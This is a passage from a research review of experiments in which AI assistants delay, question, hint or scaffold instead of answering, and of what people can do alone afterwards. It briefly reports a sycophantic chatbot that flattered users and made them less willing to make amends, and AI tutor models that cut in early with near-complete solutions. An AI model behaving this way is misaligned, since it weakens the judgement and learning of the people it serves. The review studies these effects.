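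This is good evidence that people can change their minds without an opponent. But moving away from a first leaning is not always an improvement. People may have converged because they all adopted the chatbot's suggestions, and choices about how much money to share can't be scored as right or wrong. Flattery may also do more harm in personal matters. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment on past conflicts in which people were less willing to make amends after talking with a sycophantic AI than with one designed to be the opposite. The experiment had no group without AI, so either the flattery or the challenge could have caused the difference.

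In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 participants answered difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, with help from an AI. They knew that the AI was right most of the time, and its own answer was correct on three of each person's four questions. Everyone could question the AI in a chat, but half first read an argument it had written for each of the two possible answers.

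By the end, people who had read both arguments had raised the odds they gave to the AI's answer about threefold, compared with fivefold for the others. They were more accurate when the AI was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. Overall, they were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. The people who had read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities than the others.

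These results look more like general doubt than a better ability to recognise errors. People who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer, and the researchers found no significant evidence that this depended on whether the answer was right.

The chats suggest that people needed information to correct a particular mistake. In 72 conversations across both groups, the person got the right answer although the AI's own answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the person had gotten the AI to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. In another 20, the AI had supported the right answer in that conversation.

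Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, came closest to separating the effect of specific objections from that of a general push to think. They asked 45 design students to improve a website for reporting local problems such as potholes. After a first draft, a third reviewed their work without guidance. Another third followed written prompts that led them through possible conflicts between the people affected. For the rest, an AI agent followed the same steps and wrote blunt objections to their designs on behalf of those people.

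| Average per student | Review alone | Written prompts | AI objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| How far they reconsidered what makes a design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |

Both the prompts and the objections led students to edit significantly more ideas than reviewing alone, and the two did not differ significantly. The prompts did not criticize any particular design, so a general push to look for conflicts seems to explain much of the effect. But with only 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large advantage for the AI.

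The students' responses to their doubts are some evidence that content mattered. Those with written prompts added significantly fewer new ideas than those who reviewed alone, and three of the students with prompts neither added nor revised anything. One said it would take a day or two to work out what the conflicts were. The AI gave students specific objections to answer. One student proposed having the website merge duplicate reports automatically, and the AI objected that residents might feel their efforts had been devalued. The student changed the design so that each later resident's name would be added to the existing report. Five students with the AI rewrote ideas in this way, compared with one who had the written prompts and none who reviewed alone. Han and Martelaro counted the changes but did not have anyone judge whether they improved the designs.

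## Experiments that replace answers with questions, hints or planning steps

An assistant can also help immediately but leave part of the work to the user. Someone who wants a letter of complaint to a landlord might get questions about what went wrong, or an outline instead of a draft. The user must then supply the missing part to finish the task. In contrast, an assistant that delays still gives the whole answer eventually, and one that disagrees gives the user a finished argument to accept or reject.

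Depending on the experiment, the assistant may leave out the reasons for a judgment, the steps of a solution, the wording of a text or the plan behind it. Comparing the results may show which of these parts people need to produce themselves to benefit.

### Explanations turned into questions

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of turning an AI's explanation into a question. An explanation of a bad argument might read, "This does not follow, because one dishonest politician does not make all politicians dishonest." As a question, it becomes, "If one politician is dishonest, does it follow that they all are?" The question points to the same weak step, but the reader has to decide whether it holds.

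MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* describes an experiment in which 204 people judged whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. People who were asked questions by an AI recognised significantly more of the flawed statements than people who got no feedback, and more than people who got explanations from an AI that was always correct. The questions also made people want to check more sources before making up their minds.

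Under the break-even rule, a step that only made people doubt an AI that is never wrong would do harm, so the questions must have helped in some other way. Perhaps they let people see a flaw for themselves when they would have dismissed the AI's verdict. However, people who become more suspicious of every statement will catch more flawed ones but also reject more sound ones. A gain on flawed statements alone is therefore weaker evidence that people got better at telling flawed statements from sound ones.

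Microsoft's guidance for designers, *AI-framed questioning*, recommends questions alongside AI output. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their actual users.

Experts may have little use for such questions. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) added five questions to a tool that predicts how well treatments for chronic back pain will work. In one, the clinician read that surgery's predicted success would rise from 23% to 46% if the patient expected to recover, and was asked whether that expectation could change. The six spine specialists they interviewed generally thought the questions would not help them reflect much. They already checked some of the factors, such as previous operations, and considered others, such as age, less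 important. They saw more use for the questions as reminders at the end of a long day, or for novices who might otherwise just follow the prediction. These are opinions about a prototype, and the researchers did not measure anyone's decisions.

### Hints and explaining back

A student who gets hints has to work out the steps. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, randomly gave 85 students and recent graduates one of four chatbots. Each person used it to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about coins and a balance scale. One chatbot gave a single, comprehensive answer. The other three left something to the student:

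- Explaining back. The chatbot explained something, asked the student to put it in their own words and then corrected any misunderstanding.
- Contrast. The chatbot presented counterarguments and plausible wrong answers for the student to deal with.
- Hints. The chatbot pointed towards the next step and ignored requests for the final answer. Students could press buttons for a further hint or, after an attempt, the solution.

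After each task, students answered an open question about what they had understood, and a researcher graded the answers. Students who used the ordinary chatbot averaged 1.90 out of 3 for the concept and 1.40 out of 4 for the puzzle. Students who got hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on the puzzle. This was the only difference in grades from the ordinary chatbot that was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In the other comparisons, students who used the less responsive chatbots scored about 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations higher, but with only about 21 people per group, these differences could be due to chance.

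Most students never pressed the hint or solution button. They did send significantly more messages during the puzzle than students with the ordinary chatbot, so any benefit probably came from working through the steps in conversation.

The paper's title refers to the students with the ordinary chatbot, who rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 despite their low grades. Students who had to explain the concept back rated their understanding at 4.32, but their grades averaged 2.36 out of 3. Trying to explain the concept may have shown them what they had not understood.

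The three less responsive chatbots differed from the ordinary one in more than their hints, since they also gave shorter replies and offered summaries and quizzes. All four used Llama 4 Maverick, which is much weaker than current models. If it got the puzzle wrong, students who read its complete solution would have learned a wrong answer, while students given hints would have had more chance to notice the error. Hints might have less of an advantage with a model that reliably solves the puzzle. Researchers have also studied hint-giving tutors in schools, over longer periods and with exams at the end.

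### Writing without a finished draft

Chen and Gero's six friction designs restricted writers in different ways, and comparing them helps explain why the chatbot that replied only with questions improved recall so much. The 24 participants rated their ownership of each paragraph from 1 to 5, and ratings averaged 2.00 for the ordinary chatbot. They also tried to pick out a sentence they had written from three alternatives, including a paraphrase.

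| Design | Increase in ownership | Recalled more of the text | Recognised own sentence more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only with questions | 2.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt of at least 20 words, reply about half as long | 1.92 | Yes | No |
| One sentence per reply | 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Reply visible for 15 seconds at a time, no copying | 1.21 | Yes | No |
| User drafts an answer before the reply | 1.04 | No | No |
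| Reply visible only while holding down four keys | 1.00 | Yes | No |

"Yes" means a significant improvement over the ordinary chatbot. People recognised their own sentence 63% of the time with the ordinary chatbot, about 96% of the time with the one that only asked questions, and almost always with the one that gave one-sentence replies.

Requiring a draft was the only design that did not significantly improve recall, although it seems like the most direct way to make people think. Chen and Gero point out that once people had given their view, the chatbot could still write fairly complete text for them. One participant supplied some points about space exploration and asked the chatbot to turn them into 50 to 75 words. By contrast, the design that required longer prompts kept the chatbot's contribution smaller than the user's throughout.

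The two designs that only made replies awkward to read also improved recall, although they did not ask people for ideas. Because copying was hard or impossible, people had to put the text into their own words. One participant said of the timed design, "I just wrote it myself." Composing the sentences may therefore matter more for remembering a text than supplying the initial idea. This fits the generation effect, but the researchers did not test the designs against each other on this point, and the paragraphs were very short.

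Some people also avoided the extra work. To reach the 20-word minimum, one participant added strings of repeated letters to ordinary requests, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. When the chatbot replied with one sentence at a time, some people broke the task into parts. One asked in turn for a thesis, a first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples. People sent an average of six prompts with this design, compared with two for the ordinary chatbot. They chose how to put the pieces together, which may be why they recognised their own sentences so well.

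### Comments on the user's own reasoning

An assistant can build on what the user has already worked out instead of restricting its output. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with ordinary recommendations. In a simulation, 21 people, most of them experienced investors, chose from 31 funds to manage a portfolio for a fictional, rather cautious 40-year-old. Each person used two assistants, both built on GPT-4o.

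One assistant recommended funds to buy or sell at the press of a button. The other first required people to write down the trades they planned and why, then returned their text with comments inserted in bold, for example about risk or overlap between funds. The researchers instructed this second assistant not to recommend specific funds, so people still had to decide what to do about a weakness in the plan.

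| Average per person | Comments on own plan | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 17.5 | 8.6 |
| Funds examined | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Writing the plan took about 8.4 minutes, which accounts for nearly all the extra time. People who wrote a plan also looked at more of the available funds, which suggests they did more of the analysis themselves. When they had recommendations, 45% of their trades came directly from the AI, while 23% differed from their original plan when they had comments. The two percentages measure different things, since some people might have bought a recommended fund anyway.

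The portfolios themselves hardly differed. The number of countries added varied so much between people (standard deviations of 5.9 and 4.2) that a gap of 0.7 means little. Comments improved the balance between countries more, while recommendations improved the balance between industries slightly more. Reicherts and colleagues treated the study as exploratory and did no significance tests. They also had no condition in which people wrote a plan but got no comments, so the extra analysis may have come entirely from writing the plan.

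### Planning before the draft

In the largest of these experiments, users had to decide what a text was for but could let the AI write it. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, asked 297 US workers to write two briefs each, one on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week and one on how a company should introduce hybrid work. Everyone had a chat window running GPT-5.3 next to an editable document, and the best briefs earned a £20 bonus.

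For the first brief, 153 people also had a scaffold, meaning structured support that leaves part of the work to the user. It worked as follows:

1. The person typed a request, as with any chatbot.
2. A panel appeared with editable fields for the message, the reader, what the reader should take away, the main objective, and the scope.
3. A second panel offered ways to analyse the problem, possible structures and points to consider.
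4. The AI wrote a draft based on these choices, which the person could then edit or discuss.

The AI generated the options to suit each request, so people did not face a blank form. The other 144 people could plan in the same way by typing, but nothing prompted them to. Everyone then wrote a second brief in the same session without the scaffold.

People with the scaffold wrote better first briefs, by about 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical writer with the scaffold did better than about 61% of those without it. On the second brief, they were still ahead by 0.21 standard deviations, and the drop from the first brief was not statistically significant. They rated the AI as less helpful, although their work was better.

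| | First brief, scaffold | First brief, control | Second brief, earlier scaffold | Second brief, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 27.8 | 16.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Prompt score (0–39) | – | – | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Named the topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% | 54.4% | 38.0% |

People with the scaffold took about 70% longer to write the first brief. The gain in quality stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for time, and people who had used the scaffold wrote better second briefs in about the same time as the others. The scaffold may have taught them something they could reuse. But everyone still had the AI for the second brief, so the result shows how well they worked with AI help.

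GPT-5.4, a language model, scored all the briefs for qualities such as argument, evidence and feasibility. It seemed to give higher scores to briefs with headings, which were more common in those written with the scaffold, so Kewenig and colleagues removed the formatting and had it score them again. They also had people rate 117 of the briefs and gave the model ten of these as scoring examples. On the other 107, the scaffold's advantage was about 0.44 points in the human ratings, for both first and second briefs, but only 0.07 points in the model's scores. The human raters saw the original formatting, which could explain some of the difference, but the largest gap in their ratings was in feasibility. The model's scores agreed only moderately with theirs. Both sets of scores favour the scaffold, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

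Better prompts may explain the better second briefs. The prompt score measures how clearly people told the AI what they wanted and how far they divided the work into parts. People who had used the scaffold scored significantly higher on both. However, 37% of them and 44% of the others pasted in the assignment text, which scored zero. Among those who wrote their own instructions, the averages work out to about 22.8 for people who had used the scaffold and 19.7 for the others. Slightly less than half of the overall gap therefore came from less pasting, and the rest from better instructions.

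The recall results are weaker. Three days later, people were asked only to name the topic of each brief, and most of the control group could not. Only 159 people, about half, answered this follow-up, though similar shares of both groups returned, and statistically filling in the missing answers also favoured the scaffold. But after adjustment, the odds of remembering the first topic could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.2 to 21 times as high with the scaffold. The scoring also accepted the topic of either brief as an answer for each, so someone who remembered only one topic could get credit for both by repeating it. The result for the second brief is therefore not clearly a separate finding.

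The researchers did not preregister the study, which left them more freedom in choosing what to analyse. They also tested the two panels only as a pair, so the results don't show whether naming a goal or dividing up the task mattered more.

### Which part the user has to do

In both Kewenig and colleagues' scaffold and the one Chen and Gero design that did not improve recall, people gave their ideas first and the AI could then write everything. The different tests may partly explain the different results. Chen and Gero scored how much of each paragraph people could reproduce, while Kewenig and colleagues only asked what each brief was about. Setting the goals for a text might be enough to remember its topic, but remembering its arguments might require writing them. If so, people have to do the part of the work they want to get better at or remember. A manager who only needs a sound brief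 could plan it and let the AI write it, but someone who has to defend it in a meeting may need to write the arguments too.

The part left to the user also has to be one they have not already done. The spine specialists found little value in questions about things they always checked. Some of Chen and Gero's participants preferred to write on their own and use a chatbot only for editing, by which point questions about their ideas would come too late. Other people may not know enough to do their part. One participant in Kewenig and colleagues' experiment said that choosing between goals, such as being persuasive or appealing to emotion, took expertise. Reicherts and colleagues tried to recruit investors from a site for paid online studies, but four of the first five could not answer basic questions about their investing well enough. The researchers then recruited mostly through their own networks,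 so their results apply to people who already had reasons to write down.

It is also unclear how much the users' thinking contributed to the better first briefs. Filling in the panels made people think about the reader, but it also gave the AI information about the reader. To separate these two effects, researchers could have the AI fill in the panels for some participants. If their briefs improved just as much, users would not need to do the planning themselves to get a good first draft, though doing so might still explain the better prompts afterwards.

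An assistant that can predict a user's mistake may be able to teach them while still giving a complete answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrasted the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably have given. For example, a borrower who would pick the loan with the lowest monthly payment could read why a shorter loan costs less overall. Compared with ordinary explanations, these significantly improved people's decision-making skills without reducing their accuracy.

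## Experiments that test people after the assistant is removed

Many of the experiments so far scored people while they could still use the assistant. To find out what people can do alone, researchers split the session in two. In the first part, some people practise with the assistant and others without it. In the second, everyone works alone on the same problems.

A student who copies twelve correct answers gets full marks for practice, and the missing skill shows up only in the second part, when the assistant is no longer available. Records of everyday AI use can also hide a missing skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records show how people use skills they already have much more readily than whether they are forming new ones.

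The group that practises alone also matters, because people usually improve with practice. Someone who gets slightly better with an AI may still have learned less than they would have without it. If the AI group scores lower than the group that practised alone in the second part, its members may have learned less without losing any skill they started with.

### Fractions and reading

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 every problem and its solution, so people could get the right answer just by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem, and neither skips nor wrong answers affected their pay, so the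 skips mainly measured how willing people were to keep trying.

The second experiment, with 667 people, added three easy problems at the start to measure skill. It also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples, so both groups had something removed from the screen before the test. The third experiment used reading questions in the style of the SAT, a US university admissions test. Its 201 participants answered five questions with or without AI and then three alone.

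| Result when working alone | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (fractions) | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third experiment (reading) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gaps in problems solved were significant in all three experiments, at 0.42, 0.19 and 0.42 standard deviations. The differences in skipping were significant only in the first and third.

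A skipped problem counted as unsolved, so giving up explains part of the lower scores. But in each experiment, the increase in skipping was about half the size of the gap in problems solved. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, wrong answers would still account for about half of the gap.

The first experiment may well exaggerate the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this removed 25% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it. In the most extreme case, where everyone who was dropped had stayed and solved none of the test problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%. In the second experiment, the researchers applied the three-problem minimum before anyone had the AI, and it removed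 about 12% of each group, so the six-point gap in that experiment is the better estimate for fractions.

Even that gap may partly reflect memory. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem, which people without AI had already worked on themselves.

### People who asked for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people in the AI group how they had mainly used it.

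| Main use of the AI | Number of people | Solved when working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% |
| Had no AI (comparison group) | 277 | 77% |

People who had mainly asked for answers also skipped 13% of the test problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints. This fits an older distinction in education research. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes it as the difference between *instrumental* help-seeking, where learners ask for just enough help to continue by themselves, and *executive* help-seeking, where they ask someone to do the problem or the next step for them and tend to learn less.

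The people who asked for hints did about as well as those who had no AI. This doesn't show that hints are safe, because people chose for themselves whether to ask for them, and those who prefer a hint to an answer might have learned more anyway.

The 37 people who ignored the AI solved 89% of the test problems, while the comparison group, which also practised alone, solved 77%. The AI cannot have caused this gap if they never used it, so they must have differed from the average participant in some way, such as motivation. All the groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the start, so those problems did not reveal the difference. Similar starting scores are therefore weak evidence that people who asked for hints were otherwise like everyone else.

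The results are even compatible with hints doing more harm than answers. Liu and colleagues assigned the AI at random, so the comparison group should contain the same mix of people as the AI group: about 61% who would have asked for answers, 27% for hints and 12% who would have ignored the AI. Suppose the hint-seekers would have solved 85% of the test problems after practising alone. For the comparison group to average 77%, the answer-seekers would have had to solve about 71%. Hints would then have lowered scores by nine points (from 85% to 76%) and answers by only six (from 71% to 65%). If the hint-seekers would have solved 76% alone, hints would have had no effect and answers would have lowered scores by about ten points. The results cannot show which case is correct. Liu and colleagues accept that the comparison may not be causal, and treat it as a reason to test hint-giving assistants.

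### Assigning the kind of help at random

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 1,100 people in total. They assigned participants to get direct answers from a language model, coach-like guidance from one, or no AI. After several rounds, everyone did a final round alone.

In one experiment, people had to find a word that connects three others, as "cheese" connects "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Those who had received guidance did worse in the final round than those who had worked without AI. In the other experiment, people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a bottle. Neither ready-made ideas nor a list of seven general strategies made people more original when they worked alone, and in some cases their later ideas were less original or less varied.

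Guidance can therefore leave people worse off even when they did not choose it. But a list of general strategies is a fairly crude form of coaching because, unlike a good tutor's hint, it does not respond to what the person has tried.

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people used the assistant rather than the assistant itself. They had 704 people practise fractions and then take a six-question test without AI. The assistant gave guidance by default and a complete answer only when someone explicitly asked for one. After each practice problem, some people read a short message about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice.

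People who got these messages asked for complete answers on about 12% of the practice problems, compared with 16% among people who had the assistant without them. They then solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60%. Both effects were significant in the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had planned, but would have narrowly missed significance in two-sided tests. The messages may also have made people pay more attention to the problems they did alone, so the higher test scores may not have come entirely from asking for fewer answers.

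This experiment did not clearly reproduce the loss that Liu and colleagues found. People with the assistant and no other intervention solved 62% of the test problems, and people without AI solved 65%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the true loss could also be as large as six points. If the loss was smaller than in Liu and colleagues' study, the reason may be that this assistant did not volunteer answers by default. Fewer than 40% of the people who had only the assistant ever asked it for a complete answer, whereas 61% of Liu and colleagues' AI group said that getting answers was their main use. But the experiment had no comparison group whose assistant volunteered answers, so this explanation remains a guess.

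Some help is physical and is neither a hint nor an answer. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) reports two driving-simulator studies, with 60 learners in total, in which software shared control of the car. One version of the software guided learners towards situations they could learn from. Their unaided driving improved by up to seven times as much as it did with ordinary shared control, and they had half as many collisions as people who practised without help.

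### Too little help in logic puzzles

An assistant that gives less may simply be less useful. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, tested this with 132 US graduates who used logical clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, and then alone again:

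- No AI (42 people).
- Low-information AI (47 people). They could ask once per puzzle, and the AI revealed the correct position of one object, chosen at random.
- High-information AI (43 people). The AI revealed three positions instead of one.

The AI was always right, but asking it reduced the reward for a solved puzzle by a fifth. The main measure was how many objects people placed correctly per minute.

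During the middle stage, people with the high-information AI did somewhat better than people without AI (*p* < 0.10), and afterwards they did about as well as that group. People with the low-information AI did no better than people without AI during the middle stage, and did worse once the AI was removed (*p* = 0.08). The paper calls this later gap significant, although its *p*-value is above the usual 5% threshold. It gives no effect size for the gap, but in groups of this size a *p*-value of 0.08 corresponds to roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations.

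If the effect is real, a little help was worse than more help or none. Wu and colleagues suggest that asking the AI for help interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. Sometimes the AI revealed a position that the clues had already given. In Pavlik and Koedinger's equation, such help takes time without raising the chance of success. A tutor's hint usually points to a method, but the position of one random object does not, so the result applies more to uninformative help than to hints in general.

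The high-information AI may have hurt weaker participants' later performance, although the averages don't show this. Among people who started in the lower half, those who had used this AI later placed 2.63 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.36 for those who had worked without AI. In the upper half, the figures were 5.19 with the AI and 4.82 without it. The weaker participants had asked for help more often, yet they were more likely to believe they had found a strategy. Each subgroup had only about 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

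Across both AI groups, people who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed 4.2 of the six objects correctly, compared with 5.0 for people with similar starting scores who never asked. The gap is large, about 0.8 standard deviations, but asking for help may not have caused it, because participants chose how often to ask, just as Liu and colleagues' participants chose between answers and hints.

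*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in a follow-up with 124 people by randomly assigning them to lose either 0.10 or 0.18 points for each request for help. Each request revealed one position, and a solved puzzle earned one point. People who lost 0.10 points per request made 6.7 requests on average, twice as many as those who lost 0.18.

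When they later worked alone, all the groups were about equally accurate, but the people who had paid the lower price were slower. They averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had practised without AI (a gap of about 0.5 standard deviations) and 87 for people who had paid the higher price. A modest obstacle to getting help may therefore have kept people from slowing down. Maier and colleagues also deducted points when people requested answers, but this did not improve their test scores, perhaps because the points were not worth any money.

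The follow-up also shows how assisted scores can mislead. When the researchers used middle-stage scores to predict final performance, their predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for those who had not. How long people worked before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. People chose how long to work first, so this too is only a correlation.

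### How readily AI models step in

The kind of help people get also depends on what the assistant offers without being asked. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated students in *AI Assistants Overassist*. A small language model reasoned through a problem while a second model, acting as its teacher, read the reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in once with a message. Across 1,500 problems in maths, code and brain teasers, four teacher models stepped in 90% of the time, on average after reading 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems the student would have solved without help.

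For 30 of the brain teasers, the researchers also had 25 people act as teachers with the same students.

| | Human teachers | AI teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which they stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Share of the reasoning they read first | 74% | 24% |
| Messages with the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Messages that nearly gave the solution away | 29.7% | 45.1% |

The models gave a complete or nearly complete solution in 59% of their messages, compared with 35% for humans. Most of the models' messages did not give a complete solution, although the paper's abstract says the models tended to give one.

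When the models were shown all the reasoning and whether the answer was right before deciding, they intervened on less than 3% of the problems the student had solved. Their mistake was intervening before it was clear whether the student needed help. Telling them to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference. People may have waited longer partly because they had to type each message, while a model can produce one with almost no effort.

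When the AI teachers stepped in, their messages turned a wrong answer into a right one about 26% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one about 5% of the time. But the messages did not reliably help the student solve a related problem afterwards. This is weak evidence about human learning, because the student was a simulation that could not lose patience and could recall the first problem only by rereading a record of it. The experiment is better evidence about the AI teachers. When left to choose, they often gave the kind of help that Liu and colleagues' answer-seekers had to request.

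### People who keep the assistant

The experiments with human learners used simple tasks and short sessions, which lasted about 15 minutes in Liu and colleagues' experiments and about an hour for the logic puzzles. Some evidence comes from tasks closer to ordinary work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers given AI at random learned less about an unfamiliar code library. The paper also describes research on checking claims in which AI helped people immediately, but their accuracy on new items, measured just after they used it, fell over several weeks. School trials with the same basic design have followed students for longer.

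None of these experiments shows what happens to people who will always have the assistant. In the two-stage calculation, worse unaided performance matters only if people later work unaided. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) accepts that routine skill loss looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable. It argues that the loss is not harmless when the AI is unavailable, or on the hardest tasks, where the AI makes mistakes that a less skilled person may not catch.

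Researchers could test the second part of that argument by giving everyone the AI after practice and having it answer some of the problems incorrectly. If people who had practised alone caught more of its errors, their skill would be useful even when the assistant is available. Otherwise, the case for less help would depend mainly on how often people expect to work without it.

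## Evidence from classrooms, clinics and everyday use

In the experiments so far, people mostly used an assistant for an hour or less, on tasks set by researchers. Pupils and doctors may use AI for months on work that matters to them, and they can often ignore the AI. Several teams have run randomised trials in schools, but the studies of university essays and colonoscopies described below compare different periods or people who chose differently, so other explanations for their results are harder to rule out.

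### Hints in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared an ordinary chatbot with one that gave hints. Nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey took part in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. A second group also had a chat window running GPT-4, and a third had a GPT-4 tutor that guided them with hints and did not give them the answers. Everyone then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results for all three groups:

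| Compared with students without AI | Practice problems solved | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% more | About the same |

These are relative differences. If the students without AI had solved 10 practice problems and scored 60 on the test, those with the ordinary chatbot would have solved about 15 and scored about 50. Those with the tutor would have solved about 23 and still scored about 60.

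The lower test scores after using the ordinary chatbot agree with the laboratory results of Liu and colleagues, who also found that people gave up sooner once the AI was gone. The hint-giving tutor avoided most or all of this harm, but students did not clearly learn more with it than by practising alone, even though they solved more than twice as many problems while using it.

Students who used the tutor did better than those who used the ordinary chatbot, both during practice with the AI and on the test without it. They therefore did not have to do worse in practice to protect their unaided performance. The hints may not explain this, and some of the tutor's advantage may have come from better information. The tutor also included input from teachers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and GPT-4 was much less reliable at maths in 2023 than current models are.

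It is unclear why so much successful practice did not improve test scores. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor would not give them answers. But students who had lost interest would probably not have solved so many problems. Another possibility is that the hints helped students through each problem without teaching them to find the next step themselves.

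Other school and university trials have had better results. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes one in which Harvard students learned about twice as much physics from an AI tutor as from an active-learning class, as measured by a test taken immediately afterwards. In another, AI suggestions led human tutors to ask more guiding questions and give away fewer answers, and their students were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. But neither trial compared a tutor that withheld answers with one that supplied them, so they cannot show that withholding answers caused the gains.

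### Guided corrections after mistakes

Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a tutor that was more active than the one in Turkey. More than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, used maths software called NUMI for one class period of about 50 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four versions:

- Ordinary software, moving on freely. After a wrong answer, the student saw a worked solution.
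- Ordinary software with a mastery rule. The student had to get three questions in a row right before moving on.
- AI tutor, moving on freely. The tutor offered a hint about the first step and, after a mistake, took the student through the solution one step at a time.
- AI tutor with the mastery rule.

Students without the tutor therefore got a complete solution immediately after a mistake, while students with it had to work through the correction. A week later, everyone took a four-question test, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic that other students had practised.

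Without the tutor, the mastery rule added 4.6 questions and 6.7 minutes to the first exercise and raised the share of students who got three in a row right by almost 29 percentage points. A week later, students held to the rule did no better on the test than those who could move on freely, so the extra effort was evidently not enough to produce lasting learning. Some may have reached three in a row by luck or by seeing similar problems repeatedly.

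The tutor slowed students down in a different way. Under the mastery rule, students with the tutor completed about three fewer questions in the first exercise than those without it. After a mistake, they took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer but needed about one fewer attempt, and their first answer after the mistake was right 8.5 percentage points more often. The tutor also affected who made mistakes and when, so the two groups are not fully comparable on these measures. Some of the delay was technical, because the website lagged early in the week. The lag would have held up students with the tutor more, since they exchanged more messages with the software.

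On the later test, students who had both the tutor and the mastery rule got the question matching the first exercise right 40.2% of the time, compared with 37.0% for those who had only the rule. The difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.065), and the true effect could plausibly be between zero and about six percentage points. The two groups did about equally well on the matching question from the topic they had not practised, as one would expect if what the tutor taught was specific to the topic they had practised.

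This was also the most favourable part of the results. The main measure in the analysis plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), is the gap between each student's scores on practised and unpractised topics. Across both exercises, the tutor had almost no effect on that gap without the mastery rule and added only about 0.04 of a question with it, though this estimate is imprecise. Students with the tutor also had less time left for the harder second exercise, so the trial is a poor test of whether the benefit extends to harder problems.

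In FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, Oreopoulos claims only "a little bit of benefit" for the AI. One class period may be too short to expect a larger benefit. In a follow-up trial registered as *NUMI*, students will use the software for weekly exercises during the 2026–27 school year.

### A tutor that students could ignore

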